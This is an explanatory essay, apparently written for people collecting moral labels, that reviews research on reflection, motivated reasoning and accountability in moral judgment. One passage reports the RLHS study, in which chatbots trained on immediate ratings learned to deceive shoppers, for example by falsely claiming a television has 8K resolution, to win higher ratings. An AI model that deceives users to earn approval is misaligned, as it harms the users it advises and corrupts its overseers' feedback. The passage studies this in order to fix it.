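Greene uses it to explain why most people refuse to push the man in the footbridge dilemma but would flip a switch to divert the trolley from five people toward one. On his account, the thought of pushing sets off a strong automatic alarm that deliberation rarely overrides, while the switch sets off a weak alarm or none. Consequentialist verdicts should therefore be more common among people who deliberate more and less common among people who can't deliberate.

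If Greene is right, a collector who tells raters to take their time can predict which way the labels will move. The collector would also be favoring one side of a moral dispute, perhaps without realizing it.

### What 68 studies found

Across 68 studies of sacrificial dilemmas with 14,003 participants, the average effect was g = 0.06 in the direction Greene predicts (95 percent interval 0.00 to 0.12), just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). An effect of 0.06 would shift a 50–50 split to about 52–48, and even 0.12 would shift it only to 55–45. Many of the studies compared people encouraged to think with people the researchers had hurried or distracted, so adding a thinking step to an ordinary session would probably do less.

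The studies supplied 109 separate results, which divide by method as follows:

| Method | Results | Pooled effect |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit or delay | 33 | Not significant |
| Instructions or puzzles meant to change how people think | 22 | Not significant |
| A second mental task during the judgment | 21 | Not significant |
| Tiring or stressing people | 17 | Not significant, but larger than for instructions or second tasks |
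| Several methods at once | 16 | g = −0.09 (−0.18 to 0.00) |

The last row is the most relevant to someone collecting moral labels, because most of its studies combined instructions with a delay or a time limit. The method in that row is the only one with a statistically significant effect, and that effect goes against Greene's prediction.

Small studies with negative results are also suspiciously rare. One correction for this adds 17 hypothetical missing studies and lowers the average to −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.05). Another gives −0.11 (−0.20 to −0.02), but that method tends to overcorrect, so this result is better evidence of no effect than of a reversed effect.

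A defender of the theory could reply that many of the experiments failed to make participants deliberate. Studies that confirmed their method had worked show a small but significant effect of 0.11 (0.01 to 0.21), though they don't differ reliably from the rest. Greene has said that only dilemmas with direct physical harm, such as the footbridge dilemma, properly test his theory. Studies that used only such dilemmas show an average effect of 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.13).

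Individual verdicts can change even when the average is near zero, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The individual results vary more than chance would explain. To learn whether deliberation changed individual verdicts, the collector still has to compare how often verdicts change with the noise floor.

### Telling raters to rely on reason

Simpson, however, found that telling participants to rely on reason led them to give more consequentialist verdicts, and he replicated this in a second experiment with preregistered hypotheses. The instruction had this effect whether the dilemma involved sacrificing someone else or oneself, so it didn't merely make people more casual about harming others.

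His scoring method, called process dissociation, adds dilemmas in which the harmful act would do more harm than good. Concern for the total outcome and a rule against harming both count against such an act, so only a person's response to the usual dilemmas separates the two. The consequentialist score is

U = (share of acts rejected when harm outweighs benefit) − (share rejected when benefit outweighs harm)

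A rater who rejects 90 percent of the acts that do more harm than good, and 50 percent of those that save more people, scores 0.4 on U. A rater who approves of everything scores zero, but would look like a perfect consequentialist if only approved sacrifices were counted. Across 12 studies that used this scoring and manipulated deliberation, the average effect on U was 0.11, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.23.

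The instruction "rely on reason", unlike "take your time", tells raters what kind of consideration to trust. Some may take it to mean that they should count lives and ignore their discomfort. A collector who uses this wording may get more consequentialist labels without knowing whether raters thought harder or followed a hint.

### Reflection and expertise against order and framing

A collector who wants to remove bias cares mainly about whether verdicts stop depending on irrelevant features, and less about whether they become more consequentialist. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested this on people who should have been hard to mislead: 497 with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields.

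Half the participants received instructions to reflect by considering arguments for and against their first inclination, and by imagining other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. They then had to wait 15 seconds before answering. The instructions raised the median time on the first trolley case from 49 to 98 seconds.

Each participant rated two trolley cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Flipping the switch scored 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it followed a case of pushing a man in front of the trolley or dropping him through a trapdoor. Participants seem to have matched their rating of the switch to the one they had just given.

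The framing test used a disease expected to kill 800 people. One program would certainly save 200, and the other had a one in four chance of saving everyone. Across this case and a similar one about a nuclear meltdown, 32 percent of philosophers favored the risky option when the outcomes were described in terms of lives saved, compared with 79 percent when they were described in terms of deaths. Among people from other fields, the figures were 43 and 83 percent.

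Neither reflection nor philosophical training significantly reduced either effect. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or who said they had stable opinions about them, were no less affected. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, on the philosophy site Daily Nous, other researchers have since confirmed that order affects philosophers' judgments.

The instructions did change some verdicts. Participants who reflected judged pushing and dropping more harshly, the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts. They were also less likely to give both trolley cases the same rating (39 percent, compared with 54 percent in the control group). But these changes happened whichever case came first, so the order effect remained. Someone collecting labels who looked only at how many verdicts changed could have wrongly concluded that reflection had reduced the bias.

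One objection is that the framing effect may not be an error. If people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200" and "600 will die" as "at least 600", it makes sense to prefer the certain program under the first wording and the gamble under the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second disaster that participants judged. Instead, answers about the second disaster shifted toward the choice that the first disaster's wording had encouraged. Experts, who presumably knew that the numbers were exact, should also have shown a smaller effect, but did not.

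### Cases where experts agree on the answer

In *On Second Thought*, Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) chose cases where philosophers largely agree on the answer, to check whether reflection brought other people closer to it. In one case, Wanda reads the time from a station clock that stopped days ago but happens to be right. Philosophers generally say she doesn't know the time, while many other people say she does. None of the cases required a moral verdict.

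The researchers encouraged reflection in four ways. Participants waited 40 to 60 seconds, expected double pay for the right answer, expected to explain themselves, or first solved a mathematical puzzle. Across five experiments with just over 1,800 people, participants' answers hardly changed. Those who chose to take longer didn't answer differently either.

The clearest exception was the bonus for a right answer. In the first Wanda experiment, the bonus seemed to move people toward the philosophers' view, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In a larger repeat, the bonus moved people away from that view, and the difference was significant. The researchers suspect that chance explains the reversal.

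These experiments could detect medium-sized effects but not rule out small ones. They also tested only solitary reflection. Some philosophers use "reflection" to mean something more demanding, such as a conversation in which someone varies the example and points out what each answer implies. Kneer and colleagues say they didn't test that.

### A second verdict several days later

Time alone doesn't seem to make people more certain of their judgments. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had participants rate six sacrificial dilemmas again after about a week, 49 percent of ratings changed, by an average of nearly two points on the seven-point scale. If participants had become more confident, ratings that changed but stayed on the same side of the scale should usually have become more extreme, but only 45 percent did.

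Few participants seem to have used the time to reconsider. By the third session, 46.5 percent said they had thought about or discussed at least one dilemma outside the study, and 16.2 percent said this had changed their mind about at least one. Some of those people had not changed their ratings. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* reports that reasons couldn't easily explain why its questionnaire answers changed either.

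Ratings were somewhat steadier between the second and third sessions, with a correlation of 0.74 instead of 0.66. Participants may have been settling on a view, or the less careful ones may have dropped out, so the increase only weakly supports replacing every first verdict with the second.

Averaging a rater's two verdicts does reduce noise, but new raters usually reduce it more for the same money. Suppose n raters each judge a case m times, single ratings have variance σ², and a rater's repeated ratings correlate at r. If raters' changes are independent from one session to the next, the variance of the overall average is

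σ² × (r + (1 − r)/m) ÷ n

One hundred raters who each answer once give a standard error of 0.10σ. Fifty raters who each answer twice give 0.13σ when each rater's two answers correlate at r = 0.66, although the collector pays for 100 judgments either way. The second judgment is worth buying when the collector needs to measure the noise floor or wants to model a particular person, such as the only user of an AI adviser.

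### Are deliberated verdicts more correct?

Greene also argues for deliberating on unfamiliar problems. He thinks fast reactions can be reliable only where evolution, culture or personal experience has had a chance to shape them, so trusting them elsewhere means counting on a "cognitive miracle". Deliberation also gives raters a chance to notice simple mistakes, such as misreading Ben's four years on the waiting list as four months, and to consider facts that a first impression left out.

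The same reasoning gives intuition a role where people have experience. A transplant nurse who has watched hundreds of patients recover may sense that a plan is unwise before being able to say why. If the data collector tells the nurse to weigh only the features on the screen, the nurse's label may not reflect that knowledge. Crowd workers have little experience of allocating kidneys but plenty of experience with broken promises, so there is more reason to expect deliberation to improve their labels on kidneys than on promises.

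Deliberation also needs a starting premise, and a rater who reasons flawlessly for an hour may have started from an intuition. Simpson summarizes an argument by the philosopher Sharon Street that evolution shaped our moral tendencies for reasons unrelated to moral truth. If this argument discredits the feeling that it is wrong to push someone off a bridge, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also discredit the conviction that five deaths are worse than one.

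Another worry is that people reach a verdict first and then find reasons for it. In *Individual Differences in Reliance on Intuition Predict Harsher Moral Judgments*, Ward and King asked 236 people to judge four strange acts, most of which had no obvious victim. Participants who first answered questions about their feelings, the harm and any broken rules were somewhat more lenient than those who judged first (d = 0.27). But participants who generally trust their gut remained harsher than others even after answering the questions, and were more likely to write that the acts broke moral rules. Ward and King conclude that these participants were looking for support for their first reaction, but they may have sincerely held stricter principles, which would produce the same answers.

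Daily Nous summarizes a partial defense of reflection by the philosopher Valerie Tiberius. She argues that much of the research behind such doubts is about analyzing reasons, which isn't especially important for good moral decisions. The kind of reflection she defends helps people fit their values and needs into a coherent whole, which is a much larger task than thinking about one kidney case for another minute.

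Nobody has an answer key that would settle whether pushing the man is right, but a collector can test narrower claims about deliberation:

- To test whether it catches factual errors, ask raters how long Ben has waited after their first and final verdicts. If most of the changed verdicts come from people who had misread this and then corrected themselves, even people who disagree about whom to choose can accept those changes as corrections.
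- To test whether it makes verdicts more coherent, vary the order or wording of the cases, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman did. Reflection failed their version of the test, though it might pass with other cases.
- To test whether raters stand by the result, show them both verdicts a week later without saying which came after reflection. If the labels were visible, raters might choose the reflective verdict because it sounds more respectable.

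These tests can't show that deliberation improves moral judgment in general, but they can justify keeping particular changes.

### Waiting until the outcome is known

Some verdicts are wrong because the rater mispredicted what would happen. Thinking longer won't help if the case leaves out the information needed to predict the outcome, but judging again later will if the outcome has become known by then.

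Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this problem in chatbots that give advice. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot falsely says that a certain model has it. A shopper who rates the conversation immediately will be pleased, and training on that rating rewards the lie. The researchers propose collecting the rating after the shopper learns how the purchase turned out.

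Their argument depends on whose beliefs enter the score. If s is a possible state of the world, such as the television having 8K resolution, the two kinds of rating estimate

immediate value = Σ (probability the rater gives s) × (value of the result if s is true)

hindsight value = Σ (probability the simulation gives s) × (value of the result if s is true)

A misleading answer can raise the rater's probabilities but not the simulation's, as long as the program simulating the outcome doesn't see the conversation. The chatbot therefore gains nothing by making the television sound better than it is. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even when the simulation is somewhat inaccurate, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said.

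A language model supplied the training ratings in place of human raters. The researchers then tested the resulting chatbots on 200 people in invented shopping tasks. They scored actual benefit as −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, less if the person overpaid.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
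|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, although one left its users worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Label collectors who compare AI answers by first impressions could miss a difference this large.

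The method should also work for moral advice when the rater's error is factual. Suppose an employee asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague for padding expenses, and a rater prefers the answer that promises confidentiality. If the colleague would soon find out who made the report, seeing that outcome gives the rater a good reason to reconsider. Seeing the outcome won't settle a disagreement between raters who both expect the colleague to find out but differ on whether honesty matters more than loyalty.

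Knowing the outcome can also bias raters. If Anna receives the kidney and dies in surgery, raters may call the surgeon's choice wrong even though it was reasonable on the available evidence. Philosophers discuss this as moral luck, as when people blame a drunk driver who kills someone more than one who gets home safely. A collector who wants labels on the surgeon's decision should correct raters' mistaken predictions by telling them how often such transplants succeed, without revealing how this one ended.

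## When reflection strengthens a rater's existing side

Most experiments on thinking time used trolleys, diseases and other cases in which participants had no side to defend. A rater who judges a campaign volunteer from the rival party does have a side, and can use extra time to find reasons for the verdict they already wanted. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. Some evidence suggests that it affects moral verdicts, though the best-known experiments are small. Researchers still dispute whether reflection makes it worse, so a collector who adds a reflection step to political cases should measure its effect.

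### How a rater can reason toward a verdict

Suppose a Democratic rater reads that a Democratic volunteer took down Republican yard signs at night, and the collector asks her to think for a minute. She may look for an excuse, such as the signs standing on public land, and stop once she finds one. If a Republican had done it, she might have looked for aggravating details. She may accept "everyone does it" as a defense of her own side but look for flaws in it when the other side offers it, much as people on both sides of the death penalty debate did with research they disliked. Or she may switch principles, judging her own party by the harm done (a few dollars' worth of cardboard) and the other party by a rule against theft.

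Holding the facts of the case fixed doesn't prevent this, because raters can still imagine alternatives. Effron et al. (2024), in *Motivated counterfactual thinking and moral inconsistency*, argue that people use such alternatives to justify the conclusions they prefer. The theft looks mild if the rater imagines the volunteer burning the signs instead, and bad if she imagines him putting up more of his own. She can also choose how much weight to give each alternative.

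Each of these reasons may be fair on its own. The bias lies in which reasons the rater thinks of for each party, so a collector can't detect it by reading one rater's explanation.

### Whose life for the greater good

In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) tested whether people choose a moral principle to suit the victim. They first asked 238 students which facts about a victim should matter when someone considers harming that person for a greater good. Eighty-seven percent said race should not matter, and the same share said this of nationality, so most students would have counted an effect of either as a bias.

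The first experiment used a version of the footbridge dilemma in which throwing a large man in front of the trolley would save 100 people trapped in a bus. Half the participants read about sacrificing Tyrone Payton to save members of the New York Philharmonic. The others read about sacrificing Chip Ellsworth III to save members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The researchers expected participants to assume that Tyrone was Black and Chip was white. Participants rated the act and some general principles, such as whether killing innocent people is wrong even when the result is better. The researchers combined these ratings into one score for consequentialism.

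| Participants | What the researchers varied | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 88 students | Man thrown at the trolley: Chip or Tyrone | Liberals were more willing to sacrifice Chip (p = 0.002) |
| 176 students and other adults | Injured man thrown off a sinking lifeboat: Chip or Tyrone | Liberals were more willing to sacrifice Chip (p = 0.02) |
| 144 students | Military attack: Americans kill Iraqi civilians, or Iraqis kill American civilians | Conservatives were more accepting of Iraqi deaths (p = 0.01) |
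| 92 students | The same attacks, after a word puzzle about patriotism or multiculturalism | Patriotic words made people more accepting of Iraqi deaths (4.17 against 3.59 out of 7) |

More conservative participants treated Chip and Tyrone alike, and liberals' answers did not differ reliably between Iraqi and American victims. The lifeboat version is the cleanest comparison because only the victim's name changed. When the researchers asked some of those participants whether a victim of another race would have changed their answers, 92 percent said no.

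These results are suggestive but fragile. The samples were small, and the key tests in all the experiments had p-values between just under 0.01 and 0.05. Results with this pattern often fail to hold up in larger studies. In the military case the attackers changed along with the victims, so a conservative who thought the American cause was just had a principled reason to judge the attacks differently. The word puzzle is a form of social priming, which has a poor replication record. FORRT's *Judgment and Decision Making* page, which covers 17 studies from the journal that published the experiments, has no entry for them. *Political double standards in reliance on moral foundations* does cite other evidence of double standards, from Altemeyer's research on the political right and Crawford's on the left.

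Uhlmann and colleagues didn't ask anyone to reflect, so even a perfect replication would show only that people favor a side, not that reflection makes them favor it more.

### Are better reasoners more partisan?

If reflection helps partisans defend their side, the best reasoners should be the most divided. Kahan, Dawson and colleagues tested this on 1,111 American adults in 2013, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. Participants read the results of an invented medical trial. Among patients who used a new skin cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Patients who used the cream did worse, since 75 percent of them improved compared with 84 percent of those who didn't use it, but the cream looks effective because 223 is the largest number.

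Other participants saw the same numbers presented as results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with counts of cities where crime had fallen or risen instead of counts of patients. The researchers switched the column headings for some of these participants, so that the correct answer supported the ban in one version and counted against it in the other.

People who scored well on a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers, did better on the skin-cream problem whatever their politics. On the gun problem, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited the participant's party. In the researchers' statistical model, people who got three numeracy questions right were 25 percentage points more likely to solve the gun problem if the correct answer suited their politics. For people who got seven right, the gap was 45 points. That 20-point increase has a margin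 of error of 16 points, so the true increase could be small.

The parties moved apart because numeracy helped partisans more when the correct answer was welcome, not because it made them less accurate. A highly numerate liberal Democrat was 32 percentage points more likely than a less numerate one to find the correct answer when it was welcome, and 11 points more likely when it was unwelcome, though the second difference could be chance.

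Later results are mixed. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) gave a similar problem about immigration to 746 Western Europeans. They reproduced the basic effect but found no evidence that highly numerate people were more polarized. Ballarini and Sloman reported a failed replication while testing a way to reduce bias. A 2017 guest post on the site of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, questions whether their experiment convincingly repeated the original.

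Studies of misinformation, by contrast, suggest that reflection improves accuracy without increasing partisan bias. In *Lazy, Not Biased*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) had people judge the accuracy of true and false headlines. Those who did better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer were better at telling true from false, even when the headline suited their own party. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) manipulated deliberation by having participants judge headlines quickly while doing a second task, then again with unlimited time. With more time, participants believed fewer false headlines, and the partisan gap in their judgments didn't widen.

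Greater accuracy and greater polarization can also occur together. *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States* (Pennycook et al., 2021) found that better reasoners held fewer false beliefs about the virus across countries and party lines. But it also found some evidence that better reasoners in the United States were more polarized in late 2020.

Opinions about free speech resemble moral verdicts more than judgments of headlines or tables do. *Disliked but free to speak* (2021) reports that people with higher cognitive ability more strongly support free speech for groups across the ideological spectrum. This is a correlation across people, so it can't show how a minute's reflection would affect any one person's opinion.

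### Different beliefs can look like loyalty

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that common experiments on such reasoning can't separate the effect of party loyalty from that of prior beliefs. Democrats and Republicans expect different effects from a gun ban, partly because they read different news and know different people. Even someone with no wish to protect a party will examine a surprising result more closely than an expected one.

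Suppose a Democrat and a Republican both glance at the gun table and think it shows that crime rose. Both know that such first impressions are right 70 percent of the time. Beforehand, the Democrat thought it 80 percent likely that the data would show a fall, and the Republican thought it 20 percent likely. Bayes' rule gives

odds of a fall after the glance = odds before × (0.3 ÷ 0.7)

The Democrat's odds of a fall drop from 4 to about 1.7, which is still a 63 percent chance, so the Democrat has reason to check the arithmetic. The Republican's chance drops to about 10 percent, so the Republican has little reason to check. If the first impression was wrong, only the Democrat will discover it, although neither of them cares which answer is true.

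One of Kahan and colleagues' own results fits this account. Participants with average politics and numeracy were 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed that the ban increased crime. The researchers suggest that many people of all political views expected a ban to fail, which would mean the difference came from expectations rather than party.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, adjusted for what participants already believed about the facts. Party identity still affected how they reasoned, but the effect was no larger among better reasoners. The effect of prior beliefs, however, fairly consistently grew with reasoning ability.

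The same ambiguity arises with the yard signs. A Republican rater may believe that Democratic volunteers steal signs in organized campaigns while Republicans do it as a prank, and so judge the two acts differently while applying the same principle to both. The collector can write the motive and the damage into the case. If Republican and Democratic raters then agree, their disagreement was about facts, and the clearer case has fixed the label. The collector can repair the case without settling whether party loyalty produced those beliefs.

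### The need to look consistent

People who favor their own side usually don't want others, or perhaps even themselves, to notice. Eftedal and Thomsen (2021) examined this in six studies of free speech. In two of them, participants judged two versions of a scenario that differed only in the political direction of the speech. Their first verdict followed their politics, and their second stayed consistent with the first. Participants also broadly supported equal speech rights in the abstract for both sides of contested issues. They felt much less need to be consistent about speech that most people consider too extreme.

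Uhlmann and colleagues found the same thing when 38 students judged both trolley cases. The scores for Chip and Tyrone correlated at 0.98, and 24 students gave exactly the same score twice. All of them said that race shouldn't matter. Liberals who read about Tyrone first opposed both sacrifices, while those who read about Chip first were more accepting of both. So a rater's two verdicts can match perfectly and still be biased by whichever case came first. But the evidence for that order effect is weak, because the researchers appear to have counted each student's two nearly identical answers as independent.

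Raters also have trouble noticing their own inconsistency. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?* reports two British experiments, with 814 and 1,623 people, in which participants were better at spotting inconsistency in other people's moral verdicts than in their own. They spent more time checking other people's verdicts, but this explained only a fraction of the difference.

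Some raters may see their bias and stand by it. Cusimano and Lombrozo found that people who have moral grounds for reasoning in a biased way often recognize the bias and feel justified in it. A rater who thinks that one party's victory would endanger minorities may knowingly excuse the volunteer who works against that party. More reflection won't correct a double standard that the rater endorses.

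### The swapped-group test

A collector can find out what reflection does by swapping the parties in the case, instead of asking raters to imagine the swap. Within each party, half the raters read about a volunteer from their own side and half about one from the other side. Nobody should see both versions, because the second verdict would mostly copy the first. After everyone has answered, the collector randomly assigns some raters to reflect and answer again, and simply re-asks the rest. The measure for each round is

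swapped-group gap = (share condemning the other party's volunteer) − (share condemning their own party's volunteer)

The collector should calculate the gap separately for Democrats and Republicans, then average the two. Here are invented results for a reflection group with equal numbers from each party, both equally partisan:

| | Before reflection | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Condemn their own party's volunteer | 50% | 70% |
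| Condemn the other party's volunteer | 60% | 95% |
| Condemn the volunteer, all raters | 55% | 82.5% |
| Chance that two random raters agree about the same volunteer | 50.5% | 71% |
| Swapped-group gap | 10 points | 25 points |

If a share p of raters condemns a volunteer, two raters picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so agreement rises from 50.5 to 71 percent after reflection. A collector who treats agreement as a sign of quality would adopt the reflection step. But reflection, which persuaded many raters that taking signs is wrong, persuaded more of them when the volunteer was from the other party.

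In this balanced pool the favoritism cancels out, and 82.5 percent of raters condemn each volunteer. If 80 percent of the raters were Democrats, 90 percent would condemn the Republican volunteer after reflection and 75 percent the Democratic one, compared with 58 and 52 percent before reflection. A model trained on the labels collected after reflection would learn a 15-point difference between the parties instead of a 6-point one.

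A gap can also widen because raters have become more careful. If 20 percent of the first answers were random clicks, they would shrink a true gap of 25 points to 20. Shrinking it to 10 would require 60 percent of the answers to be random, a level that hidden repeats would reveal.

A narrower gap can also be misleading. Suppose that after reflection, the share of raters who condemn their own party's volunteer rises from 50 to 90 percent, and the share who condemn the other party's rises from 70 to 97 percent. The gap falls from 20 points to 7, mostly because there is little room left below 100. But the odds of condemning the other party's volunteer rise from 2.3 to 3.6 times the odds of condemning one's own. The collector should therefore report both the gap in points and the odds ratio.

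If the re-asked raters still show a 10-point gap and the reflecting raters show a 25-point gap, the collector needs about 260 raters in each of the four groups, or 1,040 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If reflection widens the gap, the verdicts from before reflection are the better labels for these cases. They still contain the original favoritism, so the collector should recruit equal numbers from each party or weight the verdicts so that each party counts equally. This cancels the favoritism only if both parties favor their own side to the same degree, which the collector can check by comparing the gaps for each party.

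## Requiring written reasons and holding raters accountable

A rater who privately excuses her own party's volunteer might hesitate if she had to explain the excuse to someone else. Collectors can ask for a written reason with each verdict, or tell raters that someone will question them about their answers. Expecting to explain a judgment can make people more self-critical, but only under fairly narrow conditions. In moral cases, it can also push verdicts toward what the listener seems to want. Written reasons still help collectors see why raters disagree.

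### Four demands on a rater

A collector who asks for reasons could mean several things. For the kidney case, the wording might be:

- **Thinking of reasons.** "Before you answer, think of reasons that would justify your choice."
- **Writing them down.** "Explain your choice in one or two sentences."
- **Expecting to defend them.** "After the session, a member of our team will ask how you reached some of your answers."
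- **Being paid to match others.** "You will earn a bonus whenever your answer matches the majority."

The bonus doesn't require any reasons. Suppose a rater favors Anna but expects 14 of every 20 raters to choose Ben. If the rater is right, clicking on Ben will almost always win the bonus and clicking on Anna almost never will, so the rater has a motive to click on Ben while still favoring Anna. Agreement will rise, and the collector may mistake it for quality. The label has become a guess about other people, like the predictions Jakobsen and colleagues collected, but the database stores it as a moral verdict.

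### When expecting to explain a judgment helps

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation of having to justify oneself. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed its effects on a wide range of judgments and choices. Accountability is most likely to make people self-critical when they learn of it before forming an opinion, don't know the audience's views, and expect the audience to care about how they reached their judgment rather than what it was. In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock added that people need to respect the audience, and that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment.

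The usual explanation is that people avoid unnecessary mental work. The easiest course for raters is to agree with the audience if they know its view, or to defend their answer if they have already given one. Raters who can do neither have to imagine what various critics might object to, which can expose weaknesses in their own view. In a mock murder trial described in *Accountability*, telling participants that they would have to justify their verdict helped only if they were told before they saw the evidence.

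In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers list experiments in which accountability improved people's probability estimates or made them take contrary evidence more seriously. They also list experiments in which it made people commit more resources to a failing decision or get distracted by details of little relevance. The distraction should worry anyone collecting labels, because a rater who expects to explain a choice between Anna and Ben may try to use every detail on the screen.

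Tetlock and Mellers also compare judging people on their method with judging them on their results, and both can fail. When Heinz gave managers bonuses only if earnings rose, they shifted the timing of shipments to produce the rise. People judged on method may put their effort into looking rigorous. Moral labels can rarely be checked against a result, so a collector who rewards "accuracy" will usually be rewarding agreement with the majority or a supervisor, which encourages conformity.

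A notice that meets the conditions could read: "We will pick five of your answers and ask how you reached them. We have no preferred answers, and your pay doesn't depend on which options you choose." Raters should see it before the first case.

### Moral verdicts that follow the audience

*Accountability for consequential decisions* reports two experiments in which people recommended a punishment for a student accused of cheating. Participants recommended harsher punishments when they expected to explain themselves to an honor court official than when they expected to meet the student or nobody. In the second experiment, they were also harsher when they expected to meet the professor who had made the accusation than when they expected to meet the student. The differences remained even when participants learned, before writing down their decisions, that the meeting had been cancelled. Expecting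 a particular listener had therefore changed how they thought about the case, not just what they chose to say, so promising anonymity afterwards wouldn't restore the verdict they would otherwise have given.

Being accountable to an audience with unknown views can also change people's moral verdicts. In *The Impact of Accountability on Judgments of Ethical Decisions*, Silva and Simões tested 251 people, some of whom were answerable to unknown third parties for how they judged. This group judged ethically dubious decisions more harshly than people who were answerable for the outcome or not at all, though the effect depended on the decision's consequences. They may have thought more carefully, but harsher verdicts aren't necessarily better.

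Accountability could also worsen the favoritism that the swapped-group test measures. Groups tend to treat each other more competitively than individuals do. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (Wildschut, van Horen and Hart, 2015) reports that accountability widens this difference, and attributes the effect to pressure to favor one's own group. The experiment used a game about cooperation, not moral verdicts. Still, a Democratic rater who expects to explain a verdict to fellow Democrats has an extra motive to excuse the Democratic volunteer.

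### How thinking of reasons changes verdicts

In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) asked some participants to think of reasons that would justify their answers, and told them they would have to explain some answers at the end. They told others to trust their gut reactions or, in the third experiment, to think about those reactions. The three experiments had 917 participants in total, each of whom judged 48 dilemmas (12 stories in four versions each).

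The four versions are needed because a verdict on one sacrificial dilemma is ambiguous. Someone who refuses to kill one patient to save several others may be following a norm against killing, may be indifferent to the outcome, or may simply prefer to do nothing. The researchers separated these with the CNI model, named for consequences, norms and inaction. In the model, a participant follows the consequences with probability C. Otherwise the participant follows the norm with probability N. If neither decides the answer, the participant chooses inaction with probability I. The chance of approving an action only out of a general willingness to act is therefore

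u = (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

The table illustrates the four versions with an invented hospital case. The percentages are averages across all 12 of the researchers' stories.

| Action to judge | Chance of approval in the model | Gut-reaction groups | Reasons group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill a patient to save several others | C + u | 41% | 39% |
| Kill a patient to spare others mild discomfort | u | 15% | 13% |
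| Stop a colleague from killing a patient to spare others mild discomfort | C + (1 − C)N + u | 83% | 85% |
| Stop a colleague from killing a patient to save several others | (1 − C)N + u | 56% | 58% |

Subtracting the second row from the first gives C, which is 0.26 in both columns. Subtracting the second row from the fourth and dividing by 1 − C gives N, which is about 0.55 for the gut-reaction groups and 0.61 for the reasons group. So thinking of reasons made people more sensitive to norms against causing harm, but no more sensitive to consequences. The groups spent similar amounts of time on the task, which suggests that what people thought about mattered more than how long they thought.

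The effect on N was d = 0.31, but approval moved by only about two percentage points in each row. A collector who used only the standard dilemma in the first row would probably see no effect, and Ng and colleagues found no significant difference for that dilemma. The effect on N also shrank a lot when they left out five stories with possible flaws.

Participants in the reasons group expected to explain their answers, so the experiments can't separate the effect of thinking of reasons from the effect of preparing to defend them. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have moved toward socially approved answers, since people tend to think better of those who follow moral norms. They also cite experiments by Stanley and others in which people who weighed reasons after deciding rarely changed their verdicts. Asking raters for reasons after they have chosen a label will therefore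 probably document their verdict without changing it.

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, criticize the model for using a single C in all four versions, although saving lives should influence people more than preventing discomfort. They also object that the model can't represent someone who feels torn between the norm and the better outcome. Their own model adds a skip option and estimates the influences separately, and it fits their data better. Ng and colleagues' result doesn't rest entirely on the disputed assumption, because the raw percentages moved in the expected direction in every row.

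Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer found that participants skipped more often when the norm and the outcome conflicted. A collector who demands reasons but offers no skip button would force these participants to choose an answer and then justify it.

### Verdicts that raters can't explain

Some collectors may want to discard any label that the rater can't justify. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) shows how much they could lose. In versions of the switch and footbridge dilemmas posted on a website, 89 percent of participants said it was permissible for a passenger to divert the train, but only 11 percent said it was permissible for a bystander to push the man.

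The researchers then examined the explanations of 597 people who had approved of Denise's act but not Frank's. An explanation counted as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the cases and claimed that this difference mattered. The researchers set aside 267 answers that were blank or added assumptions, such as that people who walk on railroad tracks are reckless. Of the other 330 participants, 70 percent failed to give a sufficient explanation. Some wrote that their judgment was a gut feeling. Others justified Denise's act by the number of lives saved and rejected Frank's because killing is wrong, without explaining why they applied a different rule to each case.

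People found a second pair of cases harder to explain. In both, throwing a switch would save five people but cause a collision with one man. The collision was the means of saving the five in the first case and a side effect in the second. Among first answers, 56 percent approved in the first case and 72 percent in the second. This fits the principle of double effect, which holds that causing harm as a side effect can be permissible when using the same harm as a means is not. Of 23 people who judged the two cases differently and gave explanations the researchers could classify, only three gave a sufficient one.

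Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer found a similar gap with another method. To identify which moral view each participant was willing to defend, they had participants assess fictional people who criticized each other's answers. Only a minority defended the doctrine of double effect, but the distinction between means and side effects also influenced the verdicts of participants who defended other views.

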